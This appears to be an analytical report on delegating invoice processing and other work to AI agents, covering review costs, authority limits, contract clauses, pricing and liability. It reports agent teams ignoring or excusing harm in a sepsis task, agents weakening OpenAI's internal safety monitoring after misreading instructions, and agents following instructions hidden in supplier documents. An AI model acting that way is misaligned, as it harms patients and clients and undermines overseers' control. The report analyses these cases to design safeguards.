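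Whether a decision needs human review before it takes effect often depends on whether the client can undo a mistake. If the AI agent wrongly rejects an invoice, the client can apologise and pay it. If this happens with 1% of invoices and costs $15 each time, the average harm is 15 cents an invoice, so paying $1 to review each one would not be worthwhile even if reviewers caught every mistake. But if the agent pays a fraudster, the money may be gone by the next day. The client should therefore require approval before paying a new bank account and review rejections afterwards. If a bank can recall a payment only on the day it is made, a monthly review will usually be too late to recover the money.

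Developers have begun to build this distinction into their models. GitLab (2026), which sells access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reports that Google trained the model to pause for confirmation before an irreversible step. The pause helps only if the model recognises which steps are irreversible. A client can test this before relying on the model.

Automatic checks suit conditions that need no judgement, such as whether an invoice number has appeared before, but they still create work for people. A rule that flags 2% of 4,000 invoices an hour produces 80 cases, which would keep nearly three people busy at two minutes per case. A stricter rule may catch more errors but leave the client's staff less time for each case.

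Staged release slows the AI agent down at first. If it starts at 40 invoices an hour, a fault will cost no more per hour than it would with the clerks. By the rule used earlier for test invoices, 3,000 invoices in a row without an error would suggest an error rate below 0.1%. At 40 an hour, processing them would take 75 hours, and people would spend 300 hours checking them thoroughly. Staging is particularly useful for updates. If the client gives a new model to one copy of its AI agent first, a fault in the model can't affect all the copies at once.

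### People who approve all day

All of these arrangements eventually send some cases to a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work gradually damages the abilities people need to do it. Their position paper supports the argument with other people's research but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and to agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

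The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that as a system does more of the work, its operators lose the skill and knowledge they need when it fails. She called this an "irony of automation." An accounts clerk who has only approved invoices for two years may no longer know what a normal one from a given supplier looks like, and a clerk who joined after the AI agent was introduced may never have known.

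One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also think that AI systems are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second reply is weaker, because users can adapt in some ways even to fast systems.

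*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This looks more like a change of method than simple neglect, since they had stopped approving every step and intervened when something seemed wrong. This method may work well for a programmer watching one AI agent edit code, but it will be harder for someone supervising 16 agents, or for a clerk whose agent pays an invoice every second.

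Records from open-source software give a rough idea of how often people check AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

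Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. However, it was already about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of these people had always worked with little review.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little responsibility for the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for human-only work. Someone may still have looked at the changes that had no formal review, but nobody recorded doing so.

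### Planted errors

A client needs a way to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, because the approval log doesn't show the difference. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, among the items for review.

A few planted errors can show a client a lot about how careful a reviewer is. Suppose a careful reviewer catches each error with probability 0.9 and a careless one never does. A careful reviewer would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. By Holmström's informativeness principle, this result is well worth using, whereas approvals per hour mostly measure speed. With more planted errors, the client can also estimate the catch rate. If reviewers find 30 out of 50, the client can estimate that they miss about 40% of similar errors, plus or minus roughly 14 percentage points.

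Planting errors to check reviewers' attention has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a client might later use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those. A missed planted error is probably best treated as a reason for a break or a change of duties, at least when the reviewer has been approving invoices for hours.

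Some of their other remedies are familiar from agency theory. They recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, and that employers drop targets that discourage scrutiny. Other remedies deal with reviewers' attention and skill, which economic models usually leave out. For example, reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the AI agent's, and regularly process some invoices without its help.

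### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

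The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
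| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and met the extra demand with quick approvals. The company's target counted finished changes but not review, so the multitask model would also predict this.

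The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim more, because these measures miss many defects. Someone has to notice a defect before reversing the change that caused it, and people were looking less closely by then.

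The number of errors can also grow while the share of work with errors stays constant. At April 2026 usage levels, developers produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, and 1.4 times as many reversals. The loss formula depends on errors per hour, so a company can need faster detection even if the share of work with errors is steady or falling.

Programmers can usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. A client that pays invoices should hesitate to copy this company's methods, since a mistaken payment can be much harder to undo. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending for the tools.

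Figures from AI developers suggest that people are still involved in most programming work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This suggests that about one change in eight went through without a human doing either. The figure doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed, because someone who wrote a one-line instruction may have steered a change without reading the result.

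AI agents need human help much more often on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks on their own when the tasks would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. A client that assigns its reviewers evenly across all tasks will therefore waste some of their time on work that rarely needs them.

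### AI agents that check each other

Since people can't keep up, companies can have other AI agents do the reviewing, as the software company did. These agents are fast and don't get tired, but adding more of them can lead to less checking.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine. The team had a manager that divided up each job and eight programmers that each wrote one part. All nine ran on the same Claude model.

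In one job, AI agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. When teams of agents ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

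A client could not have predicted this from a single test. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

The main explanation for the sepsis results is diffusion of responsibility. AI agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Across all five models, single AI agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether an agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because another AI model identified these behaviours from the records. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less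 of the gap.

Economists usually attribute slack in teams to free riding, because each member bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit. These AI agents had no pay and no effort to save. They kept to the part of the job they had been given, which is often what a client wants. In invoice work, one AI agent might match orders, another check tax and a third make payments, and none might flag a million-dollar bill from a small stationery supplier.

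Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Peer review did not reliably help, whether separate reviewers, the programmers or the manager did it. It did not help reliably even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat in the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall.
- A safety lead, one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points on average.
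- A written safety specification from the manager raised it by about 15 points, apparently by making the programmers more cautious, since they did not test any more often.
- The safety lead and the specification together raised it by about 32 points and were the most reliable remedy.

The successful remedies did not require a bonus. They resemble the advice that human organisations should give one member both the duty to look at the work as a whole and the power to act on what that member finds. A client using several AI agents to handle its invoices could likewise give one of them the job of checking complete payments and the power to halt a batch.

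The study used only Claude models and put the same model in every role, including that of safety lead. A safety lead in this setup can notice a problem that the others ignored because it was outside their part of the job, but it is less likely to notice a mistake that it would also make.

### Several suppliers, one mistake

A second reviewer is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses a share *p* of errors, and ρ measures how strongly their misses are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is

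*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10%, and with the 40 errors an hour of the earlier illustration, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Remaining loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $80 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | $440 |
| 1 | 10% | $800 |

Two independent reviewers would bring the loss back down to what it was when the work was done at the clerks' pace. If both reviewers always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing.

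Models from different developers are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The exact figure may not carry over to current models or to work such as checking invoices, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a model from a second developer provides an independent check.

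Geis found that clients in outsourcing contracts between people used several suppliers as a defence. This defence is weaker when the suppliers rely on the same AI model. Bharti Airtel could learn from comparing its call-centre contractors because they had different managers and staff, who were unlikely to fail in the same way in the same week. But two vendors of invoice software may rent the same model. If both approve a forged invoice, the client may take their agreement as reassurance.

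Having two vendors protects the client if one goes bankrupt, raises its price or skimps on its own checks, but it offers little protection if both use the same model and that model has a fault or its developer's service is interrupted. The client should therefore ask each vendor to disclose which model it uses and to give notice when that changes.

The client can also measure how much the vendors' mistakes overlap by planting errors. Suppose it sends the same 200 forged invoices to both vendors and each misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, about two forgeries would get past both. If 14 do, the correlation is about 0.67, and the second vendor catches only six of the 20 forgeries the first missed. The client would probably do better to spend the second vendor's fee on a check that fails for different reasons, such as a fixed rule that holds any payment to a new account until a clerk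 has phoned the supplier on a number already in the records.

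## Setting and enforcing the limits of an AI agent's authority

A client needs a delegation of authority, which is a written list of what an AI agent may do, may not do and must refer to a person. For example, one rule might be that every payment to a new account is held until a clerk has phoned the supplier. This rule applies however good the agent is at spotting forgeries.

### Authority, permission and competence

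Authority differs from technical permission, which is what the client's systems let the AI agent do, and from competence, which is what the agent does well. An agent whose login can edit supplier records has permission to change bank details, and if it reliably finds the new account number in a supplier's email, it is also competent to do so. It should still not have the authority to make the change, because the email may come from a fraudster.

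A client can usually leave the limits of a human contractor's authority vague and rely on the contractor's judgement. A clerk may have a login that opens the whole accounts system and a contract that mentions only "processing invoices". Most clerks know that this doesn't cover rewriting a supplier's payment terms, even if the login allows it, and they ask when they are unsure.

An AI agent may fill that gap correctly a thousand times and then follow advice hidden in a supplier's catalogue. Its competence also varies more from task to task than a person's. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026), by Jonny Holmström (an information systems researcher, not the Nobel laureate), cites an experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less often correct on another. Holmström concludes that success at one step of a job is weak evidence about the next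 step, and warns that being capable of a task does not give an agent the authority to do it.

The client has to write down what the agent may do and also set its permissions to match. A written ban on changing bank details won't stop software whose login lets it change them. A restricted login will, but it can't enforce a limit that needs judgement, such as a rule that the agent may reject an invoice only after a proper search for a second delivery.

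An AI agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an agent may draft replies to suppliers that an employee can send with one click. An employee with a long queue may soon send every draft without checking it, and the agent then decides what suppliers are told.

### How much authority to give

Giving an AI agent wider authority reduces the cost of review but raises the residual loss. Suppose an AI agent pays one invoice in 1,000 wrongly and the client never recovers the money. A clerk's review costs $1 per payment and catches 80% of the errors. Reviewing a payment of *A* dollars then saves 0.001 × 0.8 × *A* dollars on average, which is more than $1 only if *A* is above $1,250. The client should therefore let the AI agent pay invoices up to that amount alone and require approval for larger ones.

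If the client instead raised the limit to $5,000, another 150 invoices a day, with an average value of $2,500, might go through without review. The client would save $150 a day on review, but its expected loss would rise by 150 × 0.0008 × $2,500 = $300 a day.

An AI agent that made a tenth as many errors would justify a limit of $12,500, so a client can reasonably raise the limit as evidence of the agent's competence grows. But the calculation assumes that the limit doesn't affect the errors. A fraudster who learns the limit will send forged invoices for $1,200, so the client also needs to cap the total that the agent can pay one supplier in a week.

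### Six clauses for the invoice contract

A client that buys its AI agent from a vendor needs these limits in a contract. Under a standard software subscription, which suits programs that people operate, the vendor keeps the platform running and the customer is responsible for everything anyone does with it. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), an article by the international law firm Mayer Brown, proposes borrowing terms from contracts for outsourcing business processes to people, which make the provider responsible for the work. The table adapts the article's six rewritten clauses to invoice processing.

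| Clause | Typical software subscription | Draft for the invoice contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access to a platform | The vendor will match invoices to orders and deliveries and pay those that match. Its AI agent may pay up to $1,250 to an approved account. It may not change bank details, agree new payment terms or accept liability for a claim. It must refer to a clerk any invoice with a new account or conflicting delivery records. |
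| Warranties | None: the software comes "as is" | The AI agent will work with the care of a professional accounts clerk and stay within its delegation of authority. |
| Service levels | The platform is available 99.99% of the time | The AI agent will process 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order, or the vendor will refund part of the fee. |
| Indemnity | The vendor covers only claims that its software infringes someone's intellectual property | The vendor will also cover outsiders' claims that arise because the AI agent exceeded its authority, unless the client supplied faulty data, set up the software wrongly or approved the action. |
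| Audit | A standard report for all customers | The vendor will log every decision in a readable form and send the client a copy each day. |
| Data | The vendor may use customers' data to improve its service | The client owns the invoices and payment records. The vendor may not train a model on them without consent. |

The scope clause matters most because the warranty and the indemnity both refer to it. Mayer Brown expects that if the contract defines an AI agent's limits well, vendors will be more willing to guarantee that the agent will stay within them.

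Judging the AI agent's work as if a person had done it gives both sides a familiar standard. However, the standard doesn't account for how quickly software can repeat a mistake, so the client could add to the warranty a time limit for detecting mistakes.

A vendor that processes 4,000 invoices an hour can make 40 errors an hour and still meet the 99% target. The target also gives a wrong accounting code the same weight as a payment to a fraudster. A client would do better to set a separate, much stricter target for payments to the wrong account.

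The parties also have to agree on how to measure accuracy. If they check 300 invoices and allow three errors, a vendor whose true error rate is 2% will pass about 15% of the time, while one that exactly meets the 1% target will fail about 35% of the time. If they check 3,000 invoices and allow 45 errors, each of these wrong results will occur less than 5% of the time. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends statistical tests of this kind because a single success shows little about a system whose output varies.

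The exceptions to the indemnity could remove much of its protection. If the client bears the risk of whatever its clerk approves, the vendor gains by referring doubtful invoices to the clerk, and a clerk who approves hundreds a day will not read them all. The contract should therefore limit how many invoices the AI agent refers. The parties are also likely to dispute what counts as "faulty data". After the cartridge bill was wrongly rejected, for example, the vendor could have blamed the warehouse for recording the delivery in two parts. The client can prevent this argument by listing known quirks in its records in the contract.

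The indemnity covers only other people's claims. If the AI agent sends the client's own money to a fraudster, the client has to rely on the warranty. Under either promise, the client can recover only as much as the vendor is able to pay.

The six clauses do not settle who may stop the AI agent. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, another law firm's article, describes a "kill-switch" right that lets the client suspend an AI agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. It also describes a "shadow" period, in which the AI agent processes real cases without affecting them, and a deadline for the vendor to retrain a model that is not working properly. For invoices, the client should also be able to cancel the AI agent's login without the vendor's help, in case the vendor is slow to respond.

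Law firms' articles record what lawyers advise rather than what companies sign. Geis read signed clauses, whereas Mayer Brown says it sees contracts moving in this direction but gives no count. The firm also reports that providers generally refuse to guarantee perfect service, and that companies that install AI agents often resist broad guarantees of how the agents will behave, so signed terms are probably weaker than the draft in the table.

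### An internal record of authority

A client that builds its own AI agent has no vendor to contract with, but it still has to decide what the agent may do. Jonny Holmström proposes that the client write a "delegation contract" for each job. This is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and it states what the agent may do, what evidence the agent needs before acting, when it must stop, who is accountable and how that person can withdraw the agent's authority.

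Each record places the AI agent in one of three tiers. Jonny Holmström illustrates them with customers' billing questions, but they also fit invoice processing:

| Tier | What the AI agent may do with an invoice |
|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | Recommend paying or rejecting it; a clerk decides and acts |
| 2. Conditional automation | Pay it if the order, the delivery record and a known bank account all match, and refer it otherwise |
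| 3. Delegated execution | Handle a defined class of routine invoices from start to finish, within set limits, while people monitor the results |

The line between the second and third tiers is blurred, because the AI agent acts without asking in both. The larger step is from the first to the second. Jonny Holmström treats each move up a tier as a new decision that needs its own evidence, and considers the most dangerous case to be an AI agent that does well in tests before anyone has specified its limits. Good results encourage people to use the agent more widely, and nobody can point to a rule that the wider use breaks.

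The person who runs the workflow owns the record. Technical staff supply the evidence of competence, legal and risk staff review the terms, and a senior manager approves the tier. They must reapprove the record after an incident or any material change, such as a new model, different instructions, a new data source or a shift in how often people overrule the agent.

This rule is sensible but could take a lot of staff time. If the vendor updated its model every month and each reapproval required a thorough check of 3,000 invoices, the checking would occupy nearly two people, and managers would be tempted to sign without looking. The client could instead rerun its fixed set of test invoices, which takes less work, and move the agent down to the first tier only if the results get worse.

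An internal record also doesn't bind the vendor. If the vendor can change the model without telling the client, the client won't know that reapproval is due, so the legal contract must require notice. Jonny Holmström supports the proposal with earlier research and a worked example, but has not tested whether companies that use such records make fewer costly mistakes.

### Service levels a machine can check

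If a contract promises 99% accuracy, someone has to notice when the AI agent falls short. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language for writing service levels that a program can read. It uses JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. The paper's worked example concerns speed, and the right-hand column shows how a client might write an invoice target in the same way.

| Part of the service level | Jouneaux and Cabot's example | Invoice version |
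|---|---|---|
| Scope | One named AI agent | The invoice agent |
| Precondition | None | An order and a delivery record exist |
| Measure | Time until the first token of an answer | Accuracy |
| Window | Average over the last ten messages | Average over the last 1,000 invoices |
| Condition | Less than one second | At least 99% |

The language also has a measure of drift, which is the average in the latest window minus the average in the previous one. If accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.1%, the vendor still meets the 99% target, but the 0.8-point drop may be an early sign of a fault. The client could set an alarm for any drop of more than 0.5 points.

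Such an alarm will sometimes go off by chance. When the true accuracy is 99%, the measured accuracy of two windows of 1,000 invoices typically differs by about 0.4 points through chance alone. Jouneaux and Cabot let the parties attach an uncertainty to each measure for this kind of reason. The alarm would also miss a slow decline, such as a loss of 0.2 points in every window, so the client needs the fixed target as well.

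A program can measure response time on its own, but it can calculate accuracy only after someone has established which invoices were handled correctly. Automatic service levels for invoice work therefore depend on human audits or on a set of invoices whose correct treatment the client already knows.

Jouneaux and Cabot's software is also at an early stage. It checks that the parties have written an agreement correctly but does not yet generate the monitors that would measure whether the vendor keeps to it. Users have to choose from a fixed list of measures, which includes accuracy, so a client couldn't add its own measure of payments to the wrong account.

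### Which result to measure

Even a precise target can reward the wrong thing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The effect depended greatly on what they counted:

| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with no adoption |
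|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the 180% includes autonomous AI agents, which can't release software directly, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, so a client that paid by the commit would pay 2.4 times as much for 1.3 times as many releases, or about 85% more per release.

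These developers were not paid by the line or the commit. The multitask model suggests that the gap would have been wider if they had been.

Releases are also an imperfect measure. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. They cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

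Paying only for the final result exposes the vendor to delays the client causes. If the client's staff take weeks to review changes, a vendor paid by the release loses money and will charge for that risk. Mayer Brown similarly says that in AI projects, the closer a target is to the client's business results, the more carefully the contract must state what the client has to do. One suggested bonus pays a contractor $50 a month for each second it cuts from a process, where each second is worth $100 a month to the client. But an invoice vendor could earn that bonus by skipping the search for a second delivery record.

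A reasonable compromise is to pay for the last result that the vendor controls. For invoices, this would be the number of correct payments, as estimated by audits, rather than the number opened. The client can track late fees and suppliers' complaints separately to decide whether to keep the service. It should probably not make all of these targets, since clients of human contractors were less satisfied when their contracts had more measures.

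Most traditional outsourcing vendors still charge for people's time plus a margin. In *AI agents*, lawyers Mottau and McNamara report growing interest in sharing the gains instead when AI agents do part of the work. This makes sense because a vendor that charges by the hour loses revenue whenever software replaces a clerk.

### What vendors charge for

Published prices are better evidence of practice than lawyers' advice, though large clients may negotiate different terms. They are easiest to find for customer service, where several vendors charge for each problem their AI agent resolves. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* cites a survey of 830 business software decision-makers in which 18.7% of enterprises used some form of outcome-based pricing in the first half of 2026.

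Deciding what counts as resolved is the hard part, because many customers leave without saying whether the answer helped. Fin (formerly Intercom) publishes its rules. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the rules for Salesforce's Help Agent, which Martin got from an executive. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes two other vendors.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | How long a customer must be silent |
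|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours |
| Salesforce | $2 | Two hours by message, ten minutes by phone |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 | Up to 72 hours, after which an AI model reviews the conversation |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | Up to 72 hours |

The first two may soon belong to the same company, as Salesforce (2026) has agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion.

Fin does not charge if the customer asks for a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But if a frustrated customer simply leaves, Fin counts the conversation as a resolution unless it detects the frustration and hands over to a person. If customers had given up in a fifth of the paid resolutions, the client would be paying $1.24 for each solved problem, and losing those customers would probably cost it far more.

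Salesforce's rules have the same weakness. Its executive told Martin that the company can't see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next. If a client disputes a charge, Salesforce can provide transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. That settles whether the charge was valid, but it may not settle whether anyone solved the customer's problem.

Different definitions also make success rates hard to compare. Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% across its customers, and Salesforce reports 70% on its own help site. Even one vendor's rate can rise without the work improving. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, where the AI agent merely handled the request without a person. Zendesk used to count only verified resolutions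 in its success rate and now counts both. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60%. The client's bill stays the same because Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions, but a manager who looks only at the success rate could think the AI agent had improved greatly.

A vendor may also earn more from one answer than from another. Intercom charges $9.99 when its own software, Fin, decides that a potential customer meets the client's sales criteria, and $0.99 when it decides that the person doesn't. A client could check a sample of the leads Fin accepts, or pay only for those that its sales staff confirm.

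The absence of complaints would be an even worse measure for invoices, because a supplier that is paid twice has a reason to say nothing. If the AI vendor earned a fee for every invoice that drew no complaint, it would also earn one for the duplicate. An invoice contract should instead hold back part of the fee until an audit has confirmed the payments.

### When an AI agent misreads its instructions

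According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents doing internal coding work had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI was using its own software, so no vendor's contract applied, but a client could face the same problem. For example, a clerk with a full inbox might tell an invoice agent to "stop the notifications", and the agent might turn off the warnings about duplicate payments.

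Most of the six clauses would not help at first. The AI agent might still process 99% of invoices correctly, so the vendor would meet its service level. A report that counted warnings would even show an improvement. The indemnity would not apply because no outsider would have a claim. The log could show what had happened, but only if someone read it and the AI agent could not alter it.

The scope clause should apply, but the draft above would fail the test because it doesn't mention warnings. The vendor could argue that the AI agent had followed a valid instruction from the clerk. The client needs to add that the AI agent may not switch off, filter or change any check on its own work. It should also state that everyday instructions cannot widen the AI agent's authority, and that only a named manager can do so, in writing. With these additions, turning off the warnings would breach the vendor's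 warranty.

Better wording would help the client claim compensation, but an AI agent that misreads an instruction may misread a prohibition too. The client should therefore keep the warnings in a system that the AI agent's login cannot change. A person would then have to make every legitimate change to the warnings, but this would add little work because those settings rarely need changing. This separation would be much harder if the AI agent's job were to maintain the accounts software itself, because the code it had to edit might contain the checks. In that case a person should approve any change that affects the checks before it takes effect.

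## Liability and public rules for outsourced AI work

If an AI agent exceeds its authority and pays a fraudster, somebody has to bear the loss. The AI agent can't, because it owns nothing. The vendor can pay damages, but perhaps not in full, and a vendor that knows this has less reason to be careful.

### Vendors with too little to lose

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a party with assets of $30,000 that could cause $100,000 of harm. Because the party cannot lose more than it has, it treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. It therefore takes too little care and may also take up risky activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

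Suppose a vendor's invoice software has a 2% chance each year of a fault that costs clients $1 million. A second check would cost the vendor $8,000 a year and halve that chance. The check prevents $10,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth having. Whether the vendor buys it depends on the vendor's assets and on the legal rule:

- Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the harm however careful it was. The check saves it 1% of what it stands to lose, so it buys the check only if it has at least $800,000.
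- Under a negligence rule, the vendor pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the check, buying it removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, so a vendor with $400,000 will buy it.

Shavell proves that injurers begin to take proper care at a lower level of assets under a negligence rule than under strict liability. But the result assumes that a court can tell whether the injurer took care. A vendor's testing is largely hidden from its clients, and a court may find it almost as hard to reconstruct.

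The same arithmetic is a reason not to make AI systems legal persons. If a company gave its AI agent a legal identity and a bank account with $1,000, a victim could recover at most $1,000. A vendor could get a similar result today by putting its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the owners of such a subsidiary pay, and Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the owners have assets of their own and can control what the subsidiary does.

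### Who should bear the loss from a forged invoice

A sensible allocation of losses depends on who could have prevented them most cheaply, who could observe the conduct that led to them, and who can pay. Kolt proposes a similar standard that combines the ability to prevent harm with the resources to remedy it. Access to information, such as safety test results, counts towards the ability to prevent harm.

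Kolt prefers this to asking who was at fault, because every company in the delegation chain could blame the AI agent's autonomy. A rule based on how much control a company actually exercised would be even worse, because it would reward companies for failing to control their software.

Suppose a fraudster poses as a regular supplier and emails new bank details with an invoice for $100,000, and the AI agent pays it.

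| Party | Cheapest way to prevent the loss | What it could observe | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Following a rule about new accounts, though liability would not make it more careful | The documents it opened | None |
| Client | Phoning the supplier before approving a new account | Its own records and bank payments | It has already lost the money |
| Vendor | Making the software hold payments to new accounts | The AI agent's full log, and similar frauds against other clients | Varies widely |
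| Model developer | Training the model to distrust instructions inside documents | The model's behaviour in tests, but rarely this invoice | Usually large |

Who should bear the loss from a forged change of bank details depends on which safeguard failed. If the contract required the AI agent to refer new accounts to a clerk and it didn't, the vendor should pay, because the vendor could have tested for this and had the log. If the agent did refer the account and the clerk approved it without phoning the supplier, the client should bear the loss, because its staff already have the supplier's number and a call might cost $5. If one change in 500 is a forgery that would cost $20,000, each call prevents $40 of loss on average.

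It is less clear that the developer should be liable. It may be the only party that can make the model harder to fool, and one improvement would protect every client. But the developer doesn't know what the vendor has connected the model to, and a payment system that relies on the model alone to stop forgeries is badly designed.

Ability to pay should matter least in deciding who is liable. A rich developer that has to pay for losses it could not have prevented will charge all its customers more. Full compensation can also make the client careless about its own phone calls. A contract can reduce that problem by having the client bear, say, the first $10,000 of each loss. Kolt cites a similar legal argument that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system.

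### Four legal routes to compensation

The law does not apply these tests directly. It offers several kinds of claim, most of which Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish:

- Vicarious liability makes a principal pay for wrongs that its agent commits in the course of the job, even if the principal was careful. An outsourcing firm pays for its clerks' mistakes on this basis. A client usually does not pay in this way for an independent contractor, and courts look at the contract and at who had control to tell the two relationships apart.
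- Product liability makes the suppliers of a defective product pay. In the United States, a person harmed by the product can sue any company in the supply chain over a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the care the company took is generally no defence.
- Negligent hiring or supervision concerns the principal's own conduct. A client might be liable to others for choosing an AI agent without checking it, or for failing to monitor it.
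- A contractual indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, like the one in the invoice contract. It binds only the parties that made it.

Software is hard to classify because it resembles both a product and a service. Gabison and Xian suggest that a negligence rule, with possible vicarious liability, may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous. Other scholars they cite prefer product liability because an AI agent cannot consent to a relationship with a principal. The choice matters because of hidden action. A claimant in negligence has to find out how little the vendor spent on testing, whereas a claimant under strict liability has to prove the defect but not the vendor's spending.

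For the forged invoice, the contract will probably matter most. Product liability rarely covers a purely financial loss between two businesses, and the client can't claim compensation from itself for poor supervision. The other routes to compensation matter more to outsiders, such as a supplier that goes bankrupt because the AI agent wrongly rejected its invoices.

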